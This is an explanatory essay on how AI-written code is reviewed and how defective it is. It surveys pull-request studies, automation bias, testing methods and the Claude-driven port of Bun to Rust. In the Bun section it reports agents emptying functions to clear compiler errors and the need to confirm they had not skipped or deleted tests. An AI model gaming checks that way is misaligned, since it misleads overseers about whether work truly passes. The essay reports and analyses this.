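Open-source projects review code in public, so researchers can study many of them at once. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark, and a rough sign of popularity). Of these pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that did, AI reviewers alone commented on 7,625, humans alone on 1,316, and both on 4,034. The last group is 31.1% of the reviewed pull requests, although the paper's text gives 40.34%.

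For their headline number, Duma and colleagues counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read every line before approving it. By this measure, about 61% of the pull requests at the company that doubled its output would have looked unreviewed by humans even before the increase.

The result also depends heavily on the project. Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both. In those projects, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of the human ones. Humans took part in reviewing nearly the same share of each, 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for people. In the remaining projects, the share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review works out at about 74%. In many of these cases, one person may run the agent, look at the result and merge it, though the data can't confirm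 this.

About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Someone instructing an agent may have understood its code, or may only have passed on an error message. The remaining comments include remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so even these figures are weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the code.

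*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) used a different measure, counting any formal review by a human other than the author, with or without comments. It covered merged pull requests from 224 organisations that publish AI software, between 54,000 and 162,000 per quarter. About 80% of pull requests without visible signs of AI use were reviewed in early 2024, and the rate was about the same in the middle of 2026. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with visible signs of AI use.

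That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. For example, suppose nine people each merge 10 AI-written pull requests, 8 of them reviewed, and a tenth merges 110, 66 of them reviewed. Reviewers looked at 138 of the 200, or 69%. But the average of the ten individual rates is 78%, because the busiest person counts for one tenth of the result instead of more than half. So the typical contributor's AI-written changes probably get reviewed as often as anyone's, and the shortfall comes from a few people who merge a lot of them.

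The extreme cases support this reading. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, and left them out of the figures above. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. The researchers chose these accounts by volume, regardless of whether they showed signs of AI use.

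Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code in the projects where review remained common. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as in early 2024, before there were detectable signs of AI, and 46% as many on other pull requests. Some of those other pull requests surely involved AI too, because a developer who uses an AI tool privately may leave no sign of it. Over the same period, the median regular contributor began submitting 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying this increase by the comment rates suggests that reviewers wrote between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments per contributor as before. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with pooled averages, but it matches the company whose median reviewer kept commenting on three pull requests a month. In both places, people seem to write about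 as many comments as before, while the amount of code has grown much larger.

### What reviewers now look for

Between July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company where AI tools are widespread. They received 2,590 usable responses and interviewed 24 people, most of whom reviewed unusually large amounts of code. Of the survey respondents who could compare with the time before AI, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem.

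In principle, this is a good use of human reviewers, since compilers and proofs don't settle questions like the gift card discount. Several interviewees said that AI tools now fix small errors before a person reads the code. But others had moved to larger questions because they no longer had time for small errors, which can be as serious as Heartbleed. One interviewee described an AI-written change to an email program that fixed one problem but would have spoiled the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging the change.

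In the survey, about 35% of reviewers said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. 47% said this happened more often than before AI, and 19% said less often. Reviewers also felt more pressure to be quick. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

Reviewers also get less help from authors. Almost a quarter said that at least half the time the author could not explain or justify a change, and 49% said this had become more common, while 26% said it had become rarer. Before AI, a reviewer could assume that the author had thought about each line. Now, if the author has not read the code and the reviewer approves it without comment, possibly nobody has read it. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, raised this worry with LeadDev. Honeycomb's pull requests had doubled in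 a year while its number of engineers had grown by about 40%, and its security commitments require a human to review every change. She asked whether a person could approve a change because an AI had reviewed it, when nobody at the company understood the code. She also warned that people who review all day get tired and start approving everything.

Reviewing with AI has not solved the problem of volume. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing, and most said it made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up, and if anything slightly harder. The researchers suspect that people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI, which would explain the result even if the tools help.

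The measures that respondents found most useful give the author more of the work. The most popular was expecting authors to review their own changes, by hand or with an AI tool, before asking anyone else. The next was having authors explain what a change is for. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether defects fell. About 9% of the people who received the survey answered it, and they may have had stronger views than the rest.

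Reviewers elsewhere want similar things. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests they believed an AI had largely written. Few would reject a change just because AI wrote it. They were willing to spend time on it if it was limited in scope, came with a reason and some evidence beyond passing the automatic tests, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. Rahman and colleagues point out that a correct change can still fail these conditions. If it has no explanation, the reviewer has to work out what the author should have written down.

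### Automation bias

Today, an AI has often reviewed a pull request before a human reviewer opens it. If the AI reports no problems, the human may look less carefully. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automatic aid instead of checking for oneself.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested it with students in a simulated cockpit. The students had to watch gauges and respond to certain readings. Half of them also had a computer that announced when a reading needed a response. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the computer was not, so a student who kept watching the gauges would do no worse with the computer than without it.

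The computer was usually right, but on a few occasions it failed to alert students to an event. Students with the computer responded correctly to only 59% of those events, compared with 97% for students without one. On other occasions the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

Both errors have a counterpart in code review. A human may approve a change because the AI reviewer missed its defect, or may act on an AI comment that is wrong. Someone Newman and colleagues interviewed had seen developers introduce a problem by changing working code to satisfy a plausible but wrong AI comment. In the survey, 46% of those who answered the question said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

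An experiment with professional programmers gave a result related to the one from students in a simulator. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 experts review programs, sometimes starting from an AI's review. Experts who started from an AI's review concentrated on the places it had flagged instead of searching the rest of the code. They reported more minor problems than those who worked alone, but did not report a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

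If the human mostly looks where the AI looked, the two checks are far from independent. A team could reduce the overlap by hiding the AI's comments until the human has finished a first reading. But reviewers value having the small errors out of the way before they start, and they would lose that.

Making people answer for their decisions may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. They use it to argue for audits in which developers have to explain their code to an outsider. Recording a reviewer's name when they approve code without comment is a much weaker form of accountability, particularly when the reviewer has forty more pull requests to approve that week and the company measures how quickly pull requests are merged.

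## Defects in AI-written code: what the field data show

The risk of merging code unread depends partly on how many defects it contains. To test whether coding agents write more defects than people do, researchers could randomly assign each of several hundred real tasks to a person or an agent, put all the resulting code through the same checks, and count the defects found over the next year.

The large studies fall short of this, mainly because developers choose which tasks to give to an agent. Random assignment is also getting harder to arrange. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has run trials comparing how fast developers work with and without AI tools. According to O'Reilly, the developers keenest on AI now refuse to work without it, which makes a controlled comparison nearly impossible.

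Several comparisons of defects use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. Duma and colleagues also took their review figures from it. Studies that share a dataset share its biases, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The pull requests in these studies date from late 2024 and 2025, and today's models are much better at programming.

### Reverts and security warnings

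Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people. All of them date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the study followed the merged ones for 90 days:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
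| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin have rates that differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. The agents' combined rate is about 8%, but Codex accounts for three quarters of their merges. The other four agents together have a rate of 13%, slightly above the human rate.

The comparison is also uneven because Kraishan took the human changes from 810 projects where agents were active, while at least 58% of the agents' merges in the table come from other projects. In many of those, one person may run the agent and have it fix a bad change rather than revert it. To find reverts, Kraishan checked later commits to the file each pull request had changed most and flagged those whose messages read like reverts. This method could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file, so frequently changed files would have higher revert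 rates regardless of who wrote the code.

Kraishan also searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for eight kinds of risky code, such as a password written directly into the program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Much of the difference came from passwords and other credentials, which appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones.

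A pattern like this finds suspicious text, which may or may not be a vulnerability. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Copilot wrote a line that passes a command to the operating system in a way that would let an attacker add other commands if the command included text from a user. In this case the command was fixed text, so an attacker could not change it. One of Kraishan's first patterns caused errors on a larger scale. It mistook ordinary import statements for a security risk, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold until the pattern was corrected.

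Patterns also miss vulnerabilities that, like Heartbleed, consist of something left out.

Claude Code had the highest share of pull requests with a warning, 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Per line, its warning rate was only slightly above the human rate. Kraishan could analyse only 241 of Claude Code's pull requests, so the 9.5% is about 23 pull requests.

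People still cite an older, much higher figure. According to Kraishan, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of Copilot's suggestions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable. They tested an early version of Copilot, which completed code while a person typed, and they chose situations where a mistake would be dangerous, so the 40% cannot be compared with the 2.9%.

A comparison from December 2025 contradicts Kraishan more directly. Osmani (2026) reports in *Agentic Code Review* that CodeRabbit examined 320 open-source pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people alone. Those written with AI had about 1.7 times as many problems overall and 1.5 to 2 times as many security problems. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, and the sample is small. But it looked for logic errors as well as risky patterns, and logic errors are closer to what most people mean by a defect. Neither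 study covers the models released in 2026.

### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

Since reverts miss most defects, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, 2026) worked backwards from bug fixes. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, drawn from the same Python projects and periods. Like Ray and colleagues, they identified fixes by words in the commit message. An algorithm called SZZ then attributed each bug to the earlier commit that had last changed the lines replaced by the fix.

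The researchers divided each project's history with agents into four equal periods. In every period, SZZ flagged a slightly smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the human ones as introducing bugs. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was tiny.

In an earlier evaluation that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite, only 39% of the commits that this version of SZZ flagged had caused the bug, and it found 67% of those that had. Errors like these make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 human changes and 150 of every 1,000 agent changes cause a bug. SZZ would correctly flag 67 of the human changes and about 100 of the agent changes. It would also wrongly flag about 105 changes in each group, for totals of 172 and 205, so a difference of 50% would look like one of 19%. SZZ also cannot trace a fix that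 only adds lines, such as adding a missing length check, because the fix replaces no existing lines to trace.

The mix of tasks may matter even more. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did not match the two samples by type of task, and they found that agents worked most often on documentation, dependencies (the outside libraries a program uses) and tests. A correction to a manual can't crash a program, so an agent that mostly made such corrections would seldom cause a bug, even if it programmed badly.

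*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) used a more careful method and found a less favourable result for agents. It looked for fixes that were merged within 30 days of an earlier change and touched at least one of the same files. Unrelated changes often touch the same file, so the study used an AI model to judge whether the later change in each pair repaired a problem the earlier one had introduced. A person checked 60 of the repairs the model had identified and agreed with 54.

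Over the same months, 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.7%) needed such a repair, compared with 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the real difference could be small, or agent merges could need repairs more than twice as often. Cursor had only four merges in this comparison and none of Copilot's merges needed a repair, so the result mostly reflects Codex and Devin.

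A quick repair isn't always a bad sign. In about 70% of the repairs to agents' merges, the same agent wrote both the original code and the fix. Someone who can get a fix from an agent in minutes may merge sooner and repair more, while a defect in human code may go unrepaired for more than 30 days and so not be counted. This could also explain why Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data but the highest repair rate (5.5%) among the agents in this study.

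Even so, this study deserves more weight than the other two, because it checked what each fix repaired. If its rates are right, a project that merged 1,000 agent changes instead of 1,000 human ones would need about 37 quick repairs instead of 23. That difference matters, but it is much smaller than the amount of argument over AI-written code might suggest.

### The changes that maintainers turned down

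Studies of merged code evaluate agents only on the work that maintainers accepted. In the projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged 77% of the agents' pull requests and about 85% of the human ones. A team that merged every pull request unread would also ship the ones that maintainers would have turned down.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined by hand a sample of 717 of the agents' 9,799 pull requests. Of the 353 rejected ones in the sample, 36% had clearly failed, because a test failed or a reviewer said that the change didn't work. Maintainers had rejected another 31% for reasons such as duplicating other work, and the remaining third had no visible reason for rejection. Maintainers had rejected 3,620 of the full 9,799. If 36% of those also clearly failed, then about 1,300 pull requests, or 13%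 of what the agents submitted, visibly did not work. Automated tests would have stopped some of these without a human reader, though Peralta and colleagues don't say how many.

In the sample, 79% of the 364 merged pull requests had no visible revisions after feedback and no commits from a reviewer. Reviewers requested or made changes in 15%, mostly concerning missing tests, configuration or project conventions rather than the code's main function. Review apparently made no difference to the code in that 79%, and affected these projects mainly by keeping some changes out.

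In the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, agent merges that needed a repair had received slightly less review than the others. But within a single project, a merge with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a repair. Neither figure establishes whether more review reduced later repairs, because difficult changes probably attract more discussion and also break more often.

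A company could measure the effect of human review by letting a random half of its agents' low-risk changes skip it and following both halves for a year. Nobody would have to give up AI, and the result would bear more directly on unreviewed code than a comparison between agents and people would.

### Warnings and complexity in whole projects

Some problems can't be attributed to a single change. Code can work today and still be so tangled that the next person or AI agent to edit it breaks it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looks for such problems in 806 GitHub projects that started using Cursor, an AI code editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It takes the first appearance of a Cursor settings file as the start of use, and compares how each project changed with how 1,380 similar projects that never added one changed over the same months.

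In the first month, projects added several times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from static analysis tools, which check code for likely mistakes without running it, rose by about 30% and stayed up. Code complexity, which increases with branches and loops, rose by about 42% and also stayed up. Projects with more warnings and more complexity added less code in later months.

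Most of this came from the projects' growth. After He and colleagues allowed for the size of each project's code, Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to 9%. So the AI-assisted code probably had about as many warnings per line as before. The remaining 9% suggests it was also a little more complex than it needed to be.

These were small projects, with a median of three contributors, and a settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor. But the effects were larger in projects where the people who edited that file did most of the development, as one would expect if Cursor caused the effects.

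In those months, Cursor still worked with a person at the keyboard. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) repeated the analysis for agents that work more independently and found that they also increased warnings and complexity. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) puts the increases at roughly 18% for warnings and 39% for complexity. Projects that had already used AI editors gained hardly any speed from adding agents, but their warnings and complexity rose by the same amount.

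Liu and colleagues ran static analysis on the code just before and after each of 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's signature, and found 484,366 new issues. About 89% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but not necessarily wrong. The remaining 52,000 or so were possible errors and security problems. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue.

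Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. Developers may not have repaired all of the other 77%, since an issue also disappears when someone deletes or rewrites the code around it. The study also has no human comparison group. People leave code smells too, so these figures measure how much cleanup AI-written code needs, but cannot show whether human code would have needed less.

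### How incidents can rise when the code is no worse

More code of the same quality means more failures in total, and the increase is larger if human review also covers a smaller share of changes. Suppose a team used to merge 100 changes a month of 40 lines each. With AI, it merges 200 changes a month of 60 lines each, with the same number of defects per line. Human review catches half the defects in the changes it covers, but its coverage falls from 89% of changes to 68%, as it did at the company that doubled its output.

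| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines per month | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 5 | 5 |
| Defects written | 20 | 60 |
| Defects left after review | 11 | 40 |
| Defects left per change | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Users now encounter about three and a half times as many defects. Before review, AI-written changes have as many defects as human changes of the same size. Defects per merged change have risen by nearly 80%, entirely because changes are larger and get less review, but a researcher who looked only at that rise might blame the AI for writing worse code.

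The flat revert rate at the company that doubled its output is consistent with this. Reassuring studies of single changes and alarming company-wide reports can therefore both be accurate.

### What the Faros figures can support

The most alarming report comes from Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters in which the fewest developers used AI with the two in which the most did. Its main results are:

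| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |

The first figure, which Faros describes as a tripling of the chance that a merged change causes an incident, is inconsistent with the others. If each developer merged 1.162 times as many pull requests and each pull request caused 3.427 times as many incidents, monthly incidents should have risen about fourfold for a workforce of the same size, but Faros reports 1.58 times as many.

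The figures may come from different groups of teams, because not every company records every measure, and Faros reported any measure that at least six companies supplied. Averaging percentages could also produce the gap. Suppose one team goes from 1 incident to 6 while another stays at 50, and neither team's number of pull requests changes. The average increase in incidents per pull request is 250%, but total incidents rise only from 51 to 56.

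The figures for bugs are consistent with each other. Multiplying the increase in bugs per pull request by the increase in pull requests gives about 50% more bugs per developer, close to the 54% that Faros reports. But pull requests also became 51.3% larger, so at face value, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. This calculation combines averages that may cover different teams, so it is not good evidence that the code improved. It does show that larger pull requests could account for the entire increase in bugs per pull request. Faros has not yet adjusted for pull request size but says it intends to.

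Two other features of the method favour large effects. The report has no comparison group, so its estimates of AI's effect include the effects of anything else that changed between a team's low-use and high-use quarters, such as better recording of incidents. It also leaves out measures that had no statistically significant relationship with AI use. AI agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the report is mostly about people working with AI tools.

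Faros also has a commercial interest in these results, which *AI-generated code is creating a code review burden for senior engineers* uses to promote the company's products. It gives 54% as the increase in bugs per pull request, but in the report that figure is the increase per developer. Osmani points out that both Faros and CodeRabbit sell into this market, but thinks their numbers still count as evidence because unrelated sources point the same way.

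The field data agree on the direction of the totals. The 57.9% rise in monthly incidents is plausible and about what one would expect from teams that merge more and larger changes with less review. The tripling of incidents per change is not a safe basis for decisions. Faros also reports that teams with strong engineering practices before AI did no better than the rest. If that is correct, a company cannot assume that its existing checks will still work when the volume of changes grows.

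### Failures in production

In a survey of technology leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, a large majority said their organisations had experienced at least one production failure tied to AI-written code within six months. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that these leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's code at review, but said it did worse once it was running, especially in unusual cases and when several tasks ran at once.

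This is a reasonable warning about code that reads well, but it is weak evidence about causes. Most teams in the survey often shipped AI-written code without checking it line by line, and AI now writes most of the code at most US technology companies. If AI writes 90% of a company's code and that code is as good as the rest, about 90% of the failures will still be "tied to AI". The survey also found close to twice as many critical problems in AI-written code as in human code that a colleague had reviewed, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the review.

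To show that unread AI-written code caused a failure, someone has to identify the faulty line, establish that an AI wrote it, and establish that nobody read it before the merge. Survey answers can't establish any of these. Liu and colleagues establish the first two for a fault in librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. Copilot replaced a number in a Python script with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined it. Python doesn't look up a name until it reaches the line that uses it, so the script started normally and then stopped with an error.

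The fault stayed in the project for more than three weeks before a maintainer added the missing definition. It was in a script for testing the cameras' frame rate, so it did not stop anyone's camera from working. Liu and colleagues don't say whether a person had read the change. A careful reader might well have missed the fault, because the new line looks tidier than the one it replaced. Pylint, one of the free tools the researchers used to find such faults, checks for undefined names automatically.

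## Tests and AI reviewers in place of a human reader

Pylint catches undefined names, and teams that stop reading code hope that other automatic checks can catch harder faults. These checks include tests that try many inputs and AI reviewers told to look for mistakes. The largest public trial so far is Sumner's move of Bun to Rust, in which his team merged about a million lines of AI-written code in May 2026.

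### Four checks on the discount rule

An ordinary test checks one input. For a property-based test, someone writes a rule that should always hold, and a tool tries it on hundreds of generated inputs. For the online shop, one such rule is that the customer pays 90% of any total of €100 or more. These tools tend to try values at the edge of the allowed range, so they would probably try exactly €100 and expose the code that uses `>` instead of `>=`. AI systems can write such tests too. Hypothesis, the project behind a Python tool for property-based testing, had Claude write and run them unaided, and they exposed real bugs in numpy and pandas, two popular data libraries.

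Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests again. A test that fails has "killed" the mutant, but if every test passes, the mutant survives and the tests have a gap. Suppose the shop's code correctly uses `>=`, and its only tests are for baskets of €150 and €50. The tool changes `>=` to `>`, both tests still pass, and the surviving mutant shows that no test covers a total of exactly €100.

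The tool cannot determine what a €100 basket should cost. If the code had wrongly used `>` from the start, the tool would change it to `>=`, and that mutant would survive too. Mutation testing also changes only existing lines, so it would not have revealed the missing length check that caused Heartbleed in OpenSSL.

Still, AI-written tests seem to need mutation testing. In *Improving AI-generated tests using mutation testing*, a developer asked several AI systems to write tests before the code, but they didn't. *The Verification Gap*, by robbyb910, reports that AI-written tests kill about 70% of mutants at first and about 78% after the AI is shown which ones survived.

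A team that is replacing an old program can also run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The shop could run last year's orders through its old and new price calculators and look into every order where the prices differ. If the old program used `>` and the new one uses `>=`, the prices will differ only for baskets of exactly €100, and somebody will have to decide which price is right.

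The fourth check is adversarial AI review, in which a separate AI instance receives the change and is told to find reasons it is wrong. Given the request and the line of code, it might report that a customer with a €100 basket pays full price. It might even mention the gift cards, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Lavigne's experiment

In March 2026 the programmer Peter Lavigne tried to find out what it would take for him to use AI-written code in production without reading it. *Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026) describes how he had a coding agent write FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise. The program takes a number and returns "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. The agent revised its code until it passed property-based tests, mutation testing and a check for side effects, meaning anything a function does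 besides returning its result, such as writing to a file.

ploeh blog's *property based testing is not the same as partition testing* (2021) shows how to write one of these properties. The test multiplies a random whole number by 15, which guarantees a multiple of both 3 and 5, and checks that the answer is "FizzBuzz". Similar tests cover the other three cases.

Mutation testing exposes code that no test checks, which the properties don't do. Suppose the agent leaves in a line that prints a debugging message. The tool changes the message and no test fails, so the mutant survives. The agent then has to delete the line, or someone has to write a test that checks for the message. This makes it hard for an agent to add behaviour that nobody asked for.

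Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026) quotes Lavigne's conclusion that he must always verify AI-written code, which could mean reading it, relying on automatic checks, or both. He previously thought he must always review it line by line. He found that setting up the checks took more work than reading the code would have, but he expects that to change as tools improve.

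FizzBuzz is a very easy case. A commenter on Hacker News objected that it has practically no complexity, and that the harder questions in larger programs are whether the code will be fast enough and whether people can extend it later. FizzBuzz also has the same problem as the shop's discount rule, because its four properties amount to the program written out again. The experiment shows how the checks fit together, but a fair test of whether they save reading would require a program much longer than its description.

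### How Claude ported Bun

Bun is such a program. It runs JavaScript, installs packages and runs tests, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, therefore works for Anthropic, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite. Most details of the rewrite come from his account, and Anthropic benefits if the rewrite sounds impressive.

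Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a low-level language in which programmers free memory by hand, and his team kept fixing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to port it to Rust. During that year they would not be able to fix bugs or add features.

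Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide, which is about 600 lines long according to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. The guide required the agents to keep the structure of the Zig code, even where a Rust programmer would write it differently, and to leave a note wherever Rust's ownership rules forced a change. A second document listed how long each piece of stored data had to stay in memory. AI reviewers checked both documents, and Sumner read them himself.

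The next step was a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one Claude instance wrote the Rust version, two others looked for places where it behaved differently from the Zig version or broke the guide, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning because, according to Sumner, Claude wants to get its code merged just as human authors do.

The full run failed within two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the project and kept undoing one another's work. Sumner banned the commands that caused this and divided 64 agents among four copies. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take a person reading 400 lines an hour more than three hours to read. Two AI reviewers checked every line, though none of the program worked yet.

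The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Claude removed some of them by emptying the functions that contained them, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify. When other problems recurred, he also changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

The last stage was the test suite, which makes about 1.39 million checks on Linux. It is written in TypeScript and runs on Bun, so it worked on the Rust version without translation. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. By 14 May, 11 days after the start, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped or deleted any, then merged the port. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

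The merge surprised many people. Only days earlier, Sumner had said there was "a very high chance" that he would throw the code away (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*).

Nobody read all of the new code, but Sumner compared much of it with the Zig code and spent most of the 11 days watching what the agents produced. An expert who checks samples and corrects the process provides a substantial human check, which a team that turns off review would lack.

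### A bug that compiled

Sumner shows three of the bugs that the AI reviewers caught. One was in code that closes a pipe, a channel through which Bun exchanges data with another program. Slightly shortened, the faulty line and its correction are:

```
pipe.close(on_pipe_close)              // faulty
Box::leak(pipe).close(on_pipe_close)   // corrected
```

Bun passes the pipe to libuv, a C library, which keeps the pipe's address, closes the pipe a moment later, and then calls `on_pipe_close` to free the memory. But the Rust variable `pipe` owns that memory, so Rust frees it automatically as soon as this part of the function ends. Libuv would then use freed memory, and `on_pipe_close` would free it a second time. In the corrected line, `Box::leak` stops Rust from freeing the memory automatically, so only `on_pipe_close` frees it.

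The same line would have been correct in Zig, which frees nothing automatically. The Rust compiler accepted the line because it cannot check what a C library will later do with an address. An ordinary test might well have missed the bug too, since using freed memory often has no visible effect at first. To catch it, the reviewer had to know how libuv behaves.

Many human reviewers would have missed this bug. But Sumner chose the three examples, and he doesn't report how many bugs the AI reviewers found in total or how many of their complaints were wrong. The examples therefore show that AI reviewers can find subtle faults, but not how often they do.

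### What the tests and reviewers missed

By July the team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the port, and had fixed them all. That is about one per 40,000 lines of Rust, which is very low, but the count includes only regressions that somebody had noticed, and Bun had not yet made a stable release of the port.

Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one was:

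```
assert(insert(file) == expected)           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert(file) == expected)    // Rust
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. In Zig, the program always adds the file, but in Rust, the compiler removes everything inside `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive, including the code that adds the file. A feature that updates a web page while someone edits its code therefore stopped working in some projects, though it still worked in the developers' debug builds.

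The reviewers' main task was to find differences between the Zig and Rust code, and here the two lines match almost word for word. A person comparing them could easily have missed the bug too. A test would have caught it only if the test used that feature in a release build.

A human reader would have had a better chance of catching another of the regressions. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the agents had given one of its settings a temporary value of 64, where the Zig version used 2,048. A comment in the code called the value a stand-in. It cut the number of names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that. The lower limit also exposed an old bug that Claude had copied from the Zig version. The code tried to write just past the end of the list, and a safety check in Rust stopped the program. On macOS and Linux, the team had compiled the Zig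 version without this check.

### Unsafe blocks and undefined behaviour

Critics focused on the unsafe blocks, where Rust's compiler allows operations that it cannot check. A devtake article about the merge reports 13,000 of them. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen takes this number as a sign that the port failed to deliver memory safety, which was its purpose.

By July, Sumner counted about 27,000 of 780,000 lines inside unsafe blocks, or roughly 4%. Android's Rust code has the same share and an excellent record. He adds that 78% of the blocks are a single line, such as a call to a C library. But the share matters less than whether the code around each block keeps it safe, and Android's developers give their unsafe blocks extra scrutiny.

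At least one unsafe block in Bun's code relied on an assumption that could be false. Miri is a tool that runs Rust code and reports undefined behaviour, which is any operation whose result the language does not define, so that the compiled program may do anything. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes a bug report about a type called PathString, which holds the address of a file path stored elsewhere. A programmer could create a PathString, free the path, and then ask for the PathString's contents. The program would then read freed memory, even though the programmer had written no unsafe code, because an unsafe block inside PathString made the compiler assume that the path still existed.

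Defenders on Hacker News replied that a faithful port copies the old program's faults, so these problems were already in the Zig code, and that in Rust people can at least see where to look. This is a reasonable defence of the port as a first step. Nobody expects Zig to prevent such errors, but people and agents who later work on the Rust code will assume that code outside unsafe blocks cannot cause them. That assumption is wrong until the team repairs functions like this one. Sumner reports that Miri now runs on a growing part of the code.

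*My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, by Zig's creator Andrew Kelley (2026), criticises the original code instead. According to Piirainen, Kelley calls Bun's Zig code "hacks on top of hacks" and thinks it was poor long before AI was involved. Kelley has an interest in the dispute, since Bun was one of Zig's best-known users. But if he is right about the code, a faithful port preserves those hacks.

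### Bun since the merge

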